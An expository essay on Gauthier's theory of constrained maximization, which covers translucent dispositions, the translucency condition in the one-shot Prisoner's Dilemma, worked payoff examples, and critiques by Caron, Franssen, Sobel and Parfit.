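# Translucent dispositions, from constrained maximization to agents that read each other's code

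## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and the idea of a readable disposition

A disposition is a tendency to choose in a certain way in a class of situations, such as a tendency to keep promises or to take whatever is on offer. Several philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued that self-interested agents can cooperate where standard game theory predicts that they will not, provided that others can tell, at least roughly, what dispositions they have. The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends morality as a set of constraints that rational people would accept for their own benefit. Gauthier called agents "translucent" if others can partly see their dispositions. His test case, like that of most later writers, is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who cannot make binding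 agreements.

### The dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation around 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts this history and adds a second story with the same structure, which is easier to put numbers on. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's color. Each must decide whether to hand over the cap or keep it, without knowing what the other will do. Say that each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2, so having both is worth 3 and having neither is worth 0. Giving is the cooperative act and keeping is defection. In the table, Bill's payoff comes first.

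| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives her cap, Bill gets 3 by keeping his and 2 by giving it. If she keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for him in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates giving. Rose can reason in the same way. Both keep their caps and get 1 each, although an exchange would have brought them 2 each. Bill needs to know only what the outcomes are worth to him, not what Rose wants or whether she is rational. Mutual defection, where both keep their caps, is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice.

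With these numbers, giving always lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the game is central to Gauthier's moral philosophy because each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by cooperating.

Some game theorists object that it makes no sense to ask whether cooperation is rational here. If Bill hands over his cap, then he must have preferred to do so, and the payoffs in the table don't match his preferences. The economist Robert Sugden disagrees. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, he takes the payoffs to represent what each player would choose in decisions that involve no other rational agent. Bill would pick two caps over one if the decision were his alone. That preference sets his payoffs of 3 and 2, but it doesn't determine what he should do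 when Rose is choosing too. On this reading, one can coherently claim that rational players can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though the claim still needs an argument.

### What changes when the other player can read

Suppose Rose gives with probability q. Bill's expected payoff is 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q if he keeps and 2q if he gives, so keeping is better by 1 whatever the value of q. This comparison uses the same q in both cases, so it assumes that the chance of Rose's giving does not depend on whether Bill is going to give.

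Gauthier had been working on this presupposition before the book. *The Incompleat Egoist*, a lecture he gave at Stanford (Gauthier 1983), separates two kinds of choice. In parametric choice, the chooser treats the surroundings as fixed. Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, which doesn't depend on Jane. She estimates the odds and decides. In strategic choice, the surroundings respond to the chooser. Brian now wants to go only if Jane will be there, so each must choose based on what the other expects. Gauthier argues that plain maximizing succeeds in parametric choice but fails in strategic choice, partly because a group of maximizers ends up further from its members' own goals than some non-maximizers do. Bill and Rose, with 1 each, are an example.

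But strategic choice alone does not undo the dominance argument. In the ordinary game, Rose bases her expectation about Bill on the payoffs and on what she knows of people in general. If Bill were unusually cooperative, she would have no way of noticing, and q would not change.

Now suppose that Rose can see without error whether Bill would give his cap to someone prepared to give in return, and that she gives hers if he would and keeps it if he would not. If Bill would give, q is 1 and he gets 2. If he would keep, q is 0 and he gets 1. The payoff of 3 is still in the table, but Bill cannot get it by being disposed to keep, because Rose will then keep her cap too. He is now comparing 2 with 1, rather than 3 with 2 or 1 with 0, so he does better if he is disposed to cooperate.

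In *Observable Strategies* (2009), the economist Karl Wärneryd models this as a second game built on the first. The payoffs are the same, but players choose between two dispositions described by Gauthier instead of choosing acts. A "straightforward maximizer" always takes the act with the highest expected utility, given what others do, so it always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

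| | Constrained | Straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Straightforward** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Two constrained maximizers are in equilibrium, since either one's payoff would fall from 2 to 1 if it changed type. A constrained maximizer loses nothing against a straightforward one, because it recognizes the other's type and defects. Two straightforward maximizers are in a weak equilibrium, since either would still get 1 if it alone became constrained. Constraint is therefore an advantage only when another agent is also constrained and the two can recognize each other.

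### Repetition, reputation and contracts

People cooperate for many reasons that have nothing to do with reading dispositions, and most of the game-theoretic literature is about those.

If Bill and Rose play repeatedly, each can punish the other's defection in later rounds. John Nash pointed this out in comments that Flood reproduced in his report on an early experiment, in which two colleagues played the game a hundred times. Nash described a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for good. Let d be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Against this strategy, steady cooperation yields an expected total of 2/(1 − d), while defecting from the start yields 3 + d/(1 − d), so cooperation is at least as good when d is one half or more. If the players know which round is last, they defect in it, because it is the same as the one-shot game.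 They then defect in the round before it too, since what they do there can't change the last round, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

Reputation extends the same mechanism to third parties. Rose may never deal with Bill again, but her friends might, and they will hear about the cap. A contract relies on a court instead. Both work by penalizing defection, and in the running example the penalty need only exceed 1, because keeping gains exactly 1 over giving whatever the other player does. With a penalty of 1.5, Bill gets 1.5 from keeping if Rose gives and −0.5 if she keeps, while giving gets him 2 or 0. Keeping no longer dominates, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

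A readable disposition is supposed to work without repeated play, reputation or legal enforcement. Bill and Rose meet once, nobody else finds out, no court will hear the case, and defecting on a cooperator still gives a payoff of 3. This case interests Gauthier because someone who cooperates to protect later gains is still maximizing, only over a longer period, and shows no constraint.

Another argument for cooperation is easily confused with this one because it arrives at the same two payoffs. If Rose were an exact replica of Bill, they would have to act alike, so they could only get 2 each or 1 each. Philosophers disagree about whether that gives Bill a reason to cooperate, since his act has no influence on what his replica does. The replica acts as Bill does because they have the same make-up, and it doesn't need to detect anything about him. When Rose can read Bill's disposition, it affects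 her choice because she perceives it, and the two may be quite unlike in every other respect.

### Acts and dispositions

Players may still fail to cooperate when they can see each other's acts, as an example from David Hume shows. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each needs the other's help with the harvest. The farmer who is helped today has no reason to return the help tomorrow. His neighbour expects this and does not help him, so both lose their harvest. The same happens with the caps if Rose moves second. Once Bill has handed over his cap in full view, she gets 3 by keeping hers and 2 by handing it over, so she keeps it. Bill expects this and keeps his own.

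Rose sees what Bill does, but this does not help him, because by then she has what she wanted. Before he moves, Bill needs to know how Rose will treat him once she has his cap. She has not acted yet, so he can learn this, if at all, only from a present fact about her that settles, or makes likely, what she will do.

Unlike an act, which is a single choice on a single occasion, a disposition covers a whole class of occasions, including ones that never arise. It can be conditional, such as "give to those who would give to me, keep from the rest". It also has to be firmer than an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why players who can see each other's intentions should expect each other to carry them out if there is a benefit in ignoring them. A disposition that disappeared at the moment of action would be useless to the person reading it, so it must serve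 as a commitment device, which makes an agent carry out an act that it would later have reason to avoid.

Gauthier's argument accordingly has two steps, which the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh sets out at the start of *Two Gauthiers?* The first is that it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition, because it brings the highest utility one can in practice attain with people similarly disposed. The second is that once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Readers have doubted both steps. According to *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010), the part of Gauthier's programme that has met the most scepticism is the claim that instrumentally rational agents would adopt a disposition that constrains their own future choices, and Gauthier does not explain the mechanism by which they could. Much of the later work proposes a mechanism. For the economist Robert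 Frank it is emotion, and for the philosopher Peter Danielson it is a computer program, which follows its instructions whether or not doing so benefits it at the time.

### Opaque, translucent, transparent

Gauthier calls an agent opaque if others cannot detect its disposition at all, transparent if they detect it with certainty, and translucent if they detect it imperfectly but better than by guessing. The usual dominance argument applies to opaque players, and the comparison of 2 with 1 applies to transparent ones.

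Nobody claims that people are transparent, but they often predict one another successfully, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes as a sign that they are at least translucent. It adds that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public before they act. There is also some physical evidence from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who found that people have trouble lying without giving themselves away through facial expressions they do not consciously control. Wärneryd doubts that such signs could survive in the long run, because defectors would benefit from acquiring any reliable mark of a cooperator. Every version of the theory has to deal with these mimics.

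Full transparency faces a purely logical problem. If Bill's rule is "do what Rose does" and Rose's is "do the opposite of what Bill does", no pair of acts satisfies both. Wärneryd shows that the problem is general. A player who can see which of Gauthier's two dispositions the other has can respond in four ways: give to both types, to neither, to the first only or to the second only. If these four responses count as dispositions, a complete rule must cover four types of opponent, and there are sixteen such rules. With sixteen types there are 65,536. No list of rules can be complete, because for any list one can define a rule that, against each rule on the list, does the opposite of what that rule does against itself. The new rule differs from every rule on the list in at least one case, so it is not on the list.

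So no game can let players adopt any rule and also see each other's rules perfectly. Gauthier in effect limits players to two dispositions, and the writers who work with computer programs limit them to rules that can be written as code. Wärneryd instead limits what the players see, so that each learns only which of a few broad classes the other's rule belongs to. In one of his examples, Bill learns only whether Rose's rule gives or keeps when it meets a cooperative rule, and that is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

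### A short chronology

Nigel Howard was probably the first to study such rules systematically. He avoided the circularity by stacking games in levels, so that a player at one level chooses how to respond to each possible choice at the level below. He found that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium from the third level up.

Gauthier came to the subject from moral philosophy. In *Reason and Maximization* (1975), he asked whether rational activity is the same as maximizing activity, and treated action that depends on agreement with others separately from independent action. The Stanford lecture followed in 1983 and *Morals by Agreement* in 1986. Frank took the idea into economics with an article in 1987 and a book in 1988, arguing that evolution would have favoured bodily signs that reliably show what a person is disposed to do.

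Economists were by then also studying games between idealized computers that receive a description of each other before they play. In 1992 Danielson ran simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a population of programs that differed in their ability to test one another. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave the code-reading version its standard form, program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the others' and no player gains by submitting a different one. In 2013 Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass wrote about "translucent players", whose opponents may be able to see them change strategy. Theorists have since built formal models of this middle case, in which players have only partial information about each other, and new models were still appearing in 2026.

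## Gauthier's constrained maximizer and how well it must be recognized

Roughly, a constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate. Gauthier's full definition, in chapter 6 of *Morals by Agreement*, adds conditions about benefit and fairness. These conditions determine which bargains Bill will consider and how sure he must be that Rose will cooperate before he hands over his cap.

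### What a constrained maximizer does

Gauthier distinguishes between individual strategies, each a person's best reply to what others will do, and joint strategies, which give everyone a part. With the caps, keeping is each player's individual strategy and "both give" is a joint strategy. *Le rapport entre rationalité et moralité chez David Gauthier* (Caron 1993) quotes his two-part definition of a constrained maximizer. First, Bill is disposed to play his part in a joint strategy if, were everyone to play theirs, he would do no worse than if everyone used individual strategies and would get close to what a fair bargain would give him. Second, he acts on this disposition only if, given what he actually expects of the others, he would do better than if everyone used individual strategies.

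A straightforward maximizer may also take part in a joint strategy, but only when its part is the act that gives it the most utility. It makes no concessions to bring one about.

Gauthier calls his standard of fairness "minimax relative concession". Each person first claims the most they could get from cooperation. Their concession under any proposal is the share of the gap between their starting payoff and their claim that they would have to give up. The fair outcome makes the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose Bill and Rose can use chance to decide who gives. The most Bill can claim without leaving Rose below her starting payoff of 1 is 2.5, which he would get if she always gave and he gave half the time. If both always give, he gets 2, so he concedes 0.5 out of a possible 1.5, or one third. Rose concedes the same, and no other arrangement keeps both concessions that low.

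Suppose Rose proposes that Bill give his cap for certain while she gives hers with a probability of 0.6. Bill would get 1.2, which is better than 1, and Rose would get 2.4. Bill would be conceding almost everything and Rose almost nothing. A constrained maximizer in Bill's position turns this down, because 1.2 is well short of the 2 he would get from a fair bargain.

Bill might nevertheless accept an expected payoff of 1.2 if it came from uncertainty rather than from unfair terms. Suppose he and Rose are considering a plain exchange, and he thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she will give. Giving is then worth 1.2 to him and keeping is worth 2.2. A straightforward maximizer keeps, because 2.2 is more than 1.2. A constrained maximizer gives, because it compares 1.2 with the payoff if both keep, which is 1. In this game, a constrained maximizer gives whenever it thinks the other player is more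 likely than not to give, although keeping would always bring it 1 more.

The definition refers to what others will do, not to what type of person they are. Sobel (1996), in *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?*, concludes that constrained maximizers need not exclude straightforward maximizers from the benefits of cooperation. The distinction doesn't matter between two people, since giving to someone who keeps yields 0, but it can matter in a larger group. Suppose ten neighbours can each pay 1 towards a shared project, and each payment is worth 0.5 to every one of them. If all of them pay, each ends up with 4. If one openly refuses, he gets 4.5 and the other nine get 3.5 each. The nine are still far better off than if nobody had paid, so under a literal reading of Gauthier's definition they go on paying, even though they know what type of person he is. Gauthier's argument about recognition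 therefore best fits dealings between two people, which is the case he works out.

As Sugden explains, Gauthier keeps ordinary maximizing as the default. He calls for cooperative reasoning only where, roughly, the default would lead to an outcome that people could improve for someone without making anyone else worse off.

### From transparency to translucency

Gauthier first argued for constraint in his 1975 article *Reason and Maximization*. The constrained maximizer in that article maximized when acting independently and otherwise did what everyone had agreed to do. Gauthier reasoned that such an agent has some chance of making agreements and carrying them out, while a straightforward maximizer has none, so the constrained maximizer can expect a higher payoff.

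The reasoning is sound if everyone is transparent, because nobody then makes an agreement with a straightforward maximizer or gives anything to one by mistake. It fails if people can misread each other. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* points out that the gains from cooperation have to outweigh the losses to those who pretend, so some chance of successful cooperation is not enough. Its rough condition, with a payoff of 0 for the victim, is that the chance of detecting a straightforward maximizer, multiplied by the payoff from cooperation, must exceed the payoff from mutual defection. For the caps, this means detecting more than half of them. This condition is still too lenient, since it compares the constrained maximizer's payoff with that of mutual defection and leaves out what the pretenders gain.

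In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier compares two calculations. Let c be the chance that Bill meets someone disposed to cooperate. If that person's behaviour does not depend on Bill's disposition, being straightforward is worth 1 + 2c to him, as keeping was in the ordinary game, and being constrained is worth 2c + (1 − c) = 1 + c, so he should be straightforward. But if the other person responds to his disposition, being straightforward is worth only 1, while being constrained is still worth 1 + c. Gauthier rejects the first calculation because constrained maximizers cooperate only with each other.

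The calculation that favours constraint has a weakness too, because Bill gets 1 + c only if he and the people he meets can recognize each other's dispositions. According to Caron, Derek Parfit seems to have been the one who noticed that the argument presupposed transparency, and Gauthier acknowledged that it needed knowledge of other people's dispositions. Since nobody knows with certainty what others intend, a conclusion that held only for transparent agents would have no practical application. Gauthier therefore weakened the assumption to translucency, which means that people have some ability to detect whether others are disposed to cooperate and some ability to reveal their own disposition to cooperate. Translucent people can make mistakes about each other, so he had to work out how many mistakes they could make before constraint was no longer the better disposition.

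### The translucency condition

The calculation uses a common scale. Set the payoff for defecting on a cooperator at 1 and the payoff for cooperating with a defector at 0. Write u'' for the payoff from mutual cooperation and u' for the payoff from mutual defection, so that 1 > u'' > u' > 0. Dividing the cap payoffs by 3 gives u'' = 2/3 and u' = 1/3. Three further quantities describe the population:

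- r is the share of constrained maximizers.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will take it for a cooperator, and so get 0.

Two people who meet will get u' each unless one of two things happens. If both are constrained and recognize each other, each gains u'' − u' on top of that. If only one is constrained and misjudges the other, the constrained one loses u' and the straightforward one gains 1 − u'. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability r and a straightforward one with probability 1 − r, so its expected utility is

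u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward maximizer gains only by exploiting a constrained one, so its expected utility is

u' + rq(1 − u').

Constraint pays if the constrained maximizer's total is larger. The u' at the start of each expression cancels out, which leaves

rp(u'' − u') > rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'.

Dividing both sides by rq(u'' − u') gives the translucency condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u')).

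On the right, (1 − u')/(u'' − u') is the ratio of a defector's gain from exploiting a cooperator to each cooperator's gain from mutual cooperation, and it is always greater than 1. The rest reflects the risk of meeting a straightforward maximizer. It is 0 if everyone is a constrained maximizer, and it grows without limit as constrained maximizers become rare.

For the caps, the two parts come to 2 and (1 − r)/r, so p/q must exceed 1 + 1/r. If constrained maximizers succeed in cooperating with each other 80% of the time, they must misjudge straightforward maximizers less often than the rate in the last column of the table.

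| Share constrained (r) | p/q must exceed | With p = 0.8, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 1/10 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 1/100 | 101 | 0.008 |

Caron's thesis reproduces Gauthier's derivation but prints 1 − u'' in the numerator where his own inequality gives 1 − u'. This error leads him to a threshold of 2 for an evenly divided population, and to the mistaken claim that p = 0.5 and q = 0.2 satisfy the condition. With those values, in cap payoffs, the constrained maximizer expects 1 + 0.25 − 0.1 = 1.15, while the straightforward maximizer expects 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. If q falls to 0.15, the totals become 1.175 and 1.15, and constraint is slightly better.

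Translucency requires only that others can identify a person's disposition better than by guessing, which isn't enough to make constrained maximization the better choice. Someone who guesses is as likely to trust a straightforward maximizer as a constrained one, so p/q is at most 1. Even if everyone is constrained, p/q must exceed 2 for constraint to be the better choice. People can therefore read each other better than chance and still do better by being straightforward.

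The width of that range depends on the payoffs. Caron objects that Gauthier illustrates the condition with payoffs in the same proportions as the cap payoffs, and with an evenly divided population, without arguing that either is typical. People have to adopt a disposition before they know which situations they will face, so the example ought to represent those situations fairly. Caron suggests that a banker holding other people's savings may have far more to gain from defecting. If defecting on a cooperator yields 10 rather than 3, and the other cap payoffs stay the same, the condition becomes p/q > 8 + 1/r. In an evenly divided population, the ratio then has to exceed 10 rather than 3.

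### The lone cooperator and the value of detection

Suppose everyone is a straightforward maximizer except Bill, who becomes constrained. He never meets anyone who will cooperate with him. His expected payoff is 1 − q, against 1 for everyone else, so he does worse than they do if he ever makes a mistake and only matches them if he doesn't. Being read correctly doesn't help him, because a straightforward maximizer who sees that he is ready to give his cap will still keep its own.

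A second constrained maximizer helps only slightly. In a group of 101 people with two constrained members who meet others at random, each meets the other in one encounter out of a hundred, so p/q must exceed 101. Even if p were 1, they would have to misjudge straightforward maximizers fewer than ten times in a thousand.

The condition also gives the share of constrained maximizers, r, above which constraint pays: r must exceed 1/(k − 1), where k is the ratio p/q. With a ratio of 4, constraint pays once more than a third of the people one meets are constrained. If people gradually take up whichever disposition does better, the share will grow if it starts above a third and shrink if it starts below. The model can explain how constraint persists where it is common, but not how it begins among straightforward maximizers. It might begin in a small circle whose members deal mostly with each other,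 because constraint pays according to the share of constrained maximizers among the people one actually meets. Gauthier's calculation doesn't cover this case because it assumes that meetings are random.

Since the result depends on p/q, constrained maximizers have a reason to get better at recognizing each other and at spotting pretenders. Gauthier thinks that people can refine these abilities through experience. In an evenly divided population, raising p by 0.1 or lowering q by 0.1 adds 0.05 to a constrained maximizer's expected cap payoff. Lowering q also reduces every straightforward maximizer's expected payoff by 0.1, which widens the gap between the two types further.

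But straightforward maximizers have the opposite interest, which grows stronger as cooperation spreads. In cap payoffs, a rise in q of 0.1 raises a straightforward maximizer's expected payoff by 0.2r and lowers a constrained maximizer's by 0.1(1 − r). If nine people in ten are constrained, each straightforward maximizer gains 0.18, while each constrained maximizer loses only 0.01 because it so seldom meets a straightforward one. Constrained maximizers therefore gain little from vigilance just when straightforward maximizers gain most from pretending. If reading people carefully takes any effort, constrained maximizers may stop doing it, and q will rise. Gauthier's formula does not capture this because it treats p and q as fixed.

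Raising p can also conflict with lowering q. A constrained maximizer who becomes more suspicious will trust fewer straightforward maximizers, but will also turn away more of the other constrained maximizers. Improving both requires better evidence about people.

### When cooperators misjudge each other

Gauthier's calculation leaves out the case where Bill and Rose are both constrained maximizers and Bill recognizes Rose, but she fails to recognize him. Bill then gives his cap and Rose keeps hers, so one constrained maximizer exploits another by accident. Caron mentions this omission in a note, and Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) repairs the argument by including this case and examining which values the measures of translucency can take.

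Suppose a constrained maximizer correctly recognizes another 70% of the time and mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator 20% of the time, and that people judge each other independently. When two constrained maximizers meet, both recognize each other 49% of the time, only one recognizes the other 42% of the time, and neither does 9% of the time. Only the 49% counts as a gain in Gauthier's formula, so p is 0.49 and q is 0.2. The ratio p/q is 2.45, which is too low for constrained maximization to be rational in an evenly divided population.

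The result changes once the one-sided encounters are counted correctly. They give one player 3 and the other 0, an average of 1.5, whereas the formula assigns each player 1. With this correction, a constrained maximizer expects 1.25 overall and a straightforward one 1.2, so constraint is the better disposition. The omission made constraint look worse here, but in other dilemmas it would make constraint look better than it is. For example, if mutual defection gave each player 2 and mutual cooperation gave each 2.5, a one-sided encounter would give the two players a total of 3, less than the 4 they would get if both defected.

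The required ratio of p to q also limits q itself. Because p is a probability and cannot exceed 1, q must always be below r/(1 + r). If half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers must misjudge straightforward ones less than a third of the time, however well they recognize each other. If only a tenth is constrained, they must misjudge them less than one time in eleven.

### When everyone else is choosing too

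Franssen's main criticism would stand even if the formula were complete. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning can apply only to a lone rational actor who enters a population of rule-followers. When Bill works out whether to become constrained, he treats r, p and q as facts about his surroundings. Gauthier explicitly has the individual take other people's dispositions as fixed and choose the best disposition for himself, which makes the choice parametric in the sense of his Stanford lecture. But if Rose is making the same calculation, her disposition is not yet fixed. It depends on what she expects Bill to choose, so the choice is strategic.

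We can treat this as a game in which Bill and Rose each choose a disposition and then meet. In cap payoffs, and again leaving accidental exploitation aside, two constrained maximizers get 1 + p each and two straightforward maximizers get 1 each. If one of each kind meet, the constrained maximizer gets 1 − q and the straightforward one gets 1 + 2q. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the game looks like this.

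| | Rose constrained | Rose straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill constrained** | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| **Bill straightforward** | 1.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Bill does best to become constrained if Rose does, and to stay straightforward otherwise. Mutual constraint and mutual straightforwardness are both equilibria, and the players can't work out from their rationality alone which to expect. When dispositions were perfectly visible, a player who became constrained alone lost nothing. Now such a player loses 0.2, and in this respect mutual straightforwardness has become the more stable of the two equilibria. Bill should become constrained only if he thinks the chance that Rose will do so is above one third. Gauthier's condition gives the same share for a ratio of 4, but here one third is a threshold for Bill's belief about a choice Rose has yet to make.

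With less reliable detection, even the good equilibrium disappears. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.3, a player facing a constrained opponent gets 1.5 by being constrained and 1.6 by being straightforward. Being straightforward is then better whatever the other player does, although both would prefer that both be constrained, so the choice between dispositions is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Franssen concludes that two rational actors will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* identifies a similarly demanding requirement that Gauthier does not mention. Each player must be able to detect the other's disposition, and how well each can do so must be common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Bill gives only if he thinks that Rose probably will. Whether she will depends on whether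 she can see that he is constrained, so he needs to know how well she judges people. She in turn needs to know what he thinks of her judgement. Two people who can read each other well might still both keep their caps, because neither is sure of the other's ability to do so.

Game theorists call a game like the one in the table an assurance game. Each player is willing to cooperate if sure enough that the other will, so the difficulty is giving each that assurance. Gauthier came to a similar view, though not necessarily for Franssen's reasons. According to Uzan-Milofsky's *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006), Gauthier stopped defending *Morals by Agreement* from 1993 and decided that the Prisoner's Dilemma had been the wrong starting point. He now held that a theory of rational cooperation had to solve an assurance game, in which trust, plans and intentions matter, not just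 a single calculation. He still hoped to derive morality from rational agreement but set aside the language of utility and maximization.

### Constrained maximizers who fail to cooperate

In the cases so far, two constrained maximizers have cooperated whenever they recognized each other. Sobel examined Gauthier's wording closely and constructed cases in which they recognize each other but do not cooperate.

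One of them is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that he calls "stretched". Suppose that having both caps is worth 6 instead of 3, and the other payoffs stay at 2, 1 and 0. Exchanging caps still gives Bill and Rose 2 each, which is better than both keeping. But if they toss a coin to decide who hands over a cap and who ends up with both, they get 3 each on average. A fair bargain would select this outcome, and Gauthier's constrained maximizers take part in a joint strategy only if it brings them close to it. If Bill and Rose can't toss a coin together, the best they can do on equal terms is for each to decide separately at random, giving with a probability of two thirds. Each then gets about 2.33 on average, which is two thirds of the possible gain over keeping. It is unclear from the definition whether that is close enough. On a strict reading it is not, so they both keep their caps and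 get 1 each, as two straightforward maximizers would.

Gauthier held, in correspondence, that the lack of a shared coin toss should not prevent cooperation when people could gain from cooperating without one. Measuring fairness against the arrangements actually available could loosen the definition to allow for this. Sobel considered such revisions but stressed that they would have drawbacks of their own.

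He also argued that constrained maximizers may be unable to handle some coordination problems. Suppose two friends want to meet at either a cinema or a bookshop, and one prefers the cinema while the other prefers the bookshop. Each gets 4 if they meet at his own favourite, 3 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they miss each other. If they choose separately, and each goes to his own favourite with probability 4/7, each can expect only 12/7, or about 1.7. Both would do better by meeting at either place, but they disagree about which of these two joint strategies to choose.

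Constraint makes each friend willing to play a part in a joint plan, but it doesn't settle which plan. Transparency may make this worse, because each friend can see that the other is waiting to find out what they will do. Sobel thought that such agents might be unable to decide on anything. The same loop can arise between any two agents who each cooperate only if the other does.

Gauthier could reply that this is not a task for constrained maximization, since he leaves coordination to ordinary maximizing. Sugden doubts that ordinary maximizing can achieve coordination. In his example, two footballers have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance if they split up. Their coach tells them to go right. One player answers that this is a good idea only if his teammate also goes right, and that the coach has given the teammate no reason to do so either.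 On Sugden's account, the coach is answering "What should we do?", whereas the player is asking what he should do given what he expects his teammate to do.

A constrained maximizer already asks something like the coach's question when it looks for a joint strategy in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so Sugden recommends applying constrained maximization to coordination problems too. This would help the footballers, for whom one plan is clearly best. The two friends would still need something to single out a meeting place, such as a habit or a landmark they both notice, because they could read each other's willingness to cooperate and still not know where to meet.

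### Gauthier's grounds for assuming translucency

Gauthier gives fairly weak grounds for thinking that people recognize each other as well as the numbers above require. He presents translucency as a more realistic assumption than transparency or opacity, and says that the relevant abilities can improve with experience. Caron observes that he does not explain what those abilities are.

Caron thinks they must rely on a system of signs, which might include ordinary language or body language, and which must be reliable enough to predict what people will do. He argues that this counts against Gauthier, because such abilities would give a maximizer a reason to abandon constraint rather than adopt it. A straightforward maximizer who learns which signs Rose looks for can try to display them, which is the problem of mimics again. An ability to reveal a cooperative disposition supports Gauthier only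 if people who lack the disposition find it harder to give the same signs.

Parfit (2001) similarly says that, in terms of self-interest, it would be best to appear to have the useful dispositions while remaining really prudent. He nonetheless grants Gauthier's claim that people are too translucent to deceive others, so that he can test the rest of the theory, but Gauthier's numbers depend on that claim.

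Everyday experience cannot settle the matter, since most people can recall both seeing through someone and being fooled. Applying the condition requires knowing how often people trust those who go on to cooperate and how often they trust those who go on to defect. Knowing their overall accuracy is not enough. If nine people in ten cooperate, someone who trusts everybody will be right 90% of the time but will also trust every defector, so p and q are both 1 and a defector does better than a cooperator.

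## Does a good disposition make the cooperative act rational?

Suppose Bill and Rose talk in the morning, and Rose correctly judges that Bill would give his cap to someone prepared to give in return. In the afternoon, each privately seals a bag that is supposed to contain their cap. They will swap bags and never meet again. Rose has put her cap in, and Bill knows it. He ends up with 2 if he puts his own cap in and 3 if he hands over an empty bag.

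In the morning, Bill had a good reason to be a constrained maximizer, because Rose would otherwise have kept her cap. But that reason depended on how his disposition affected Rose, and nothing he does now can change what she saw. McClennen (1988) observes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that a constrained maximizer benefits from the opportunities his disposition brings, not from the choices he makes once he has them. Bill already has his opportunity, so Gauthier still has to show that Bill should give.

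### Gauthier's principle

Gauthier accepts that Bill would knowingly pass up the act with the higher utility, but he applies the standard of utility to dispositions instead of acts. On his account, a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect his choices to yield at least as much utility as the choices he would make with any other disposition. A particular choice is rational if and only if it expresses a rational disposition. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this link between disposition and choice the Inheritance Principle.

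Comparing Bill's acts favors the empty bag, 3 to 2, while comparing his dispositions favors constraint, 2 to 1. Both comparisons are correct, but Gauthier holds that only the second settles what Bill should do. This principle has some intuitive appeal, because anyone who rejects it but agrees that constraint is the best disposition must say that a perfectly rational person would be disposed to choose irrationally.

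### Making oneself act irrationally

Parfit held that it can be irrational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he defended the theory that the rational act is the one that would make the agent's own life go best. He granted that people who follow this theory may do worse than people who don't, because others refuse to make agreements with them, but he denied that this counts against the theory. As Darwall reconstructs the defence, the theory can imply both that Bill should acquire a cooperative disposition and that his act of giving is irrational. These claims are consistent because acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts.

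Parfit supported this with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Someone is about to use a threat to extort something valuable from you, and the threat will work only if you are rational enough to respond to it. You have a drug that makes people behave at random for a short time. It is rational to take the drug, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the danger lasts. But whatever you do under its influence is not rational, since the drug protects you because your behaviour no longer depends on your reasons. So it can be rational to acquire a motive, and irrational to lose it, even when acting on it is not rational.

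Gauthier can accept this verdict because a drugged person follows no principle, whereas a constrained maximizer chooses according to one. Parfit therefore also considered the claim that if it is rational to make yourself believe that some way of acting is rational, then acting that way is rational. Gauthier rejects this claim too. A wishful thinker who confuses hopes with expectations may do best by following a rule that corrects for the habit, but the rational act is still the one he would choose if he judged his chances accurately. The rule is useful only because it brings him closer to that act. Gauthier therefore limits his principle to fully rational agents, who have no such weaknesses to correct.

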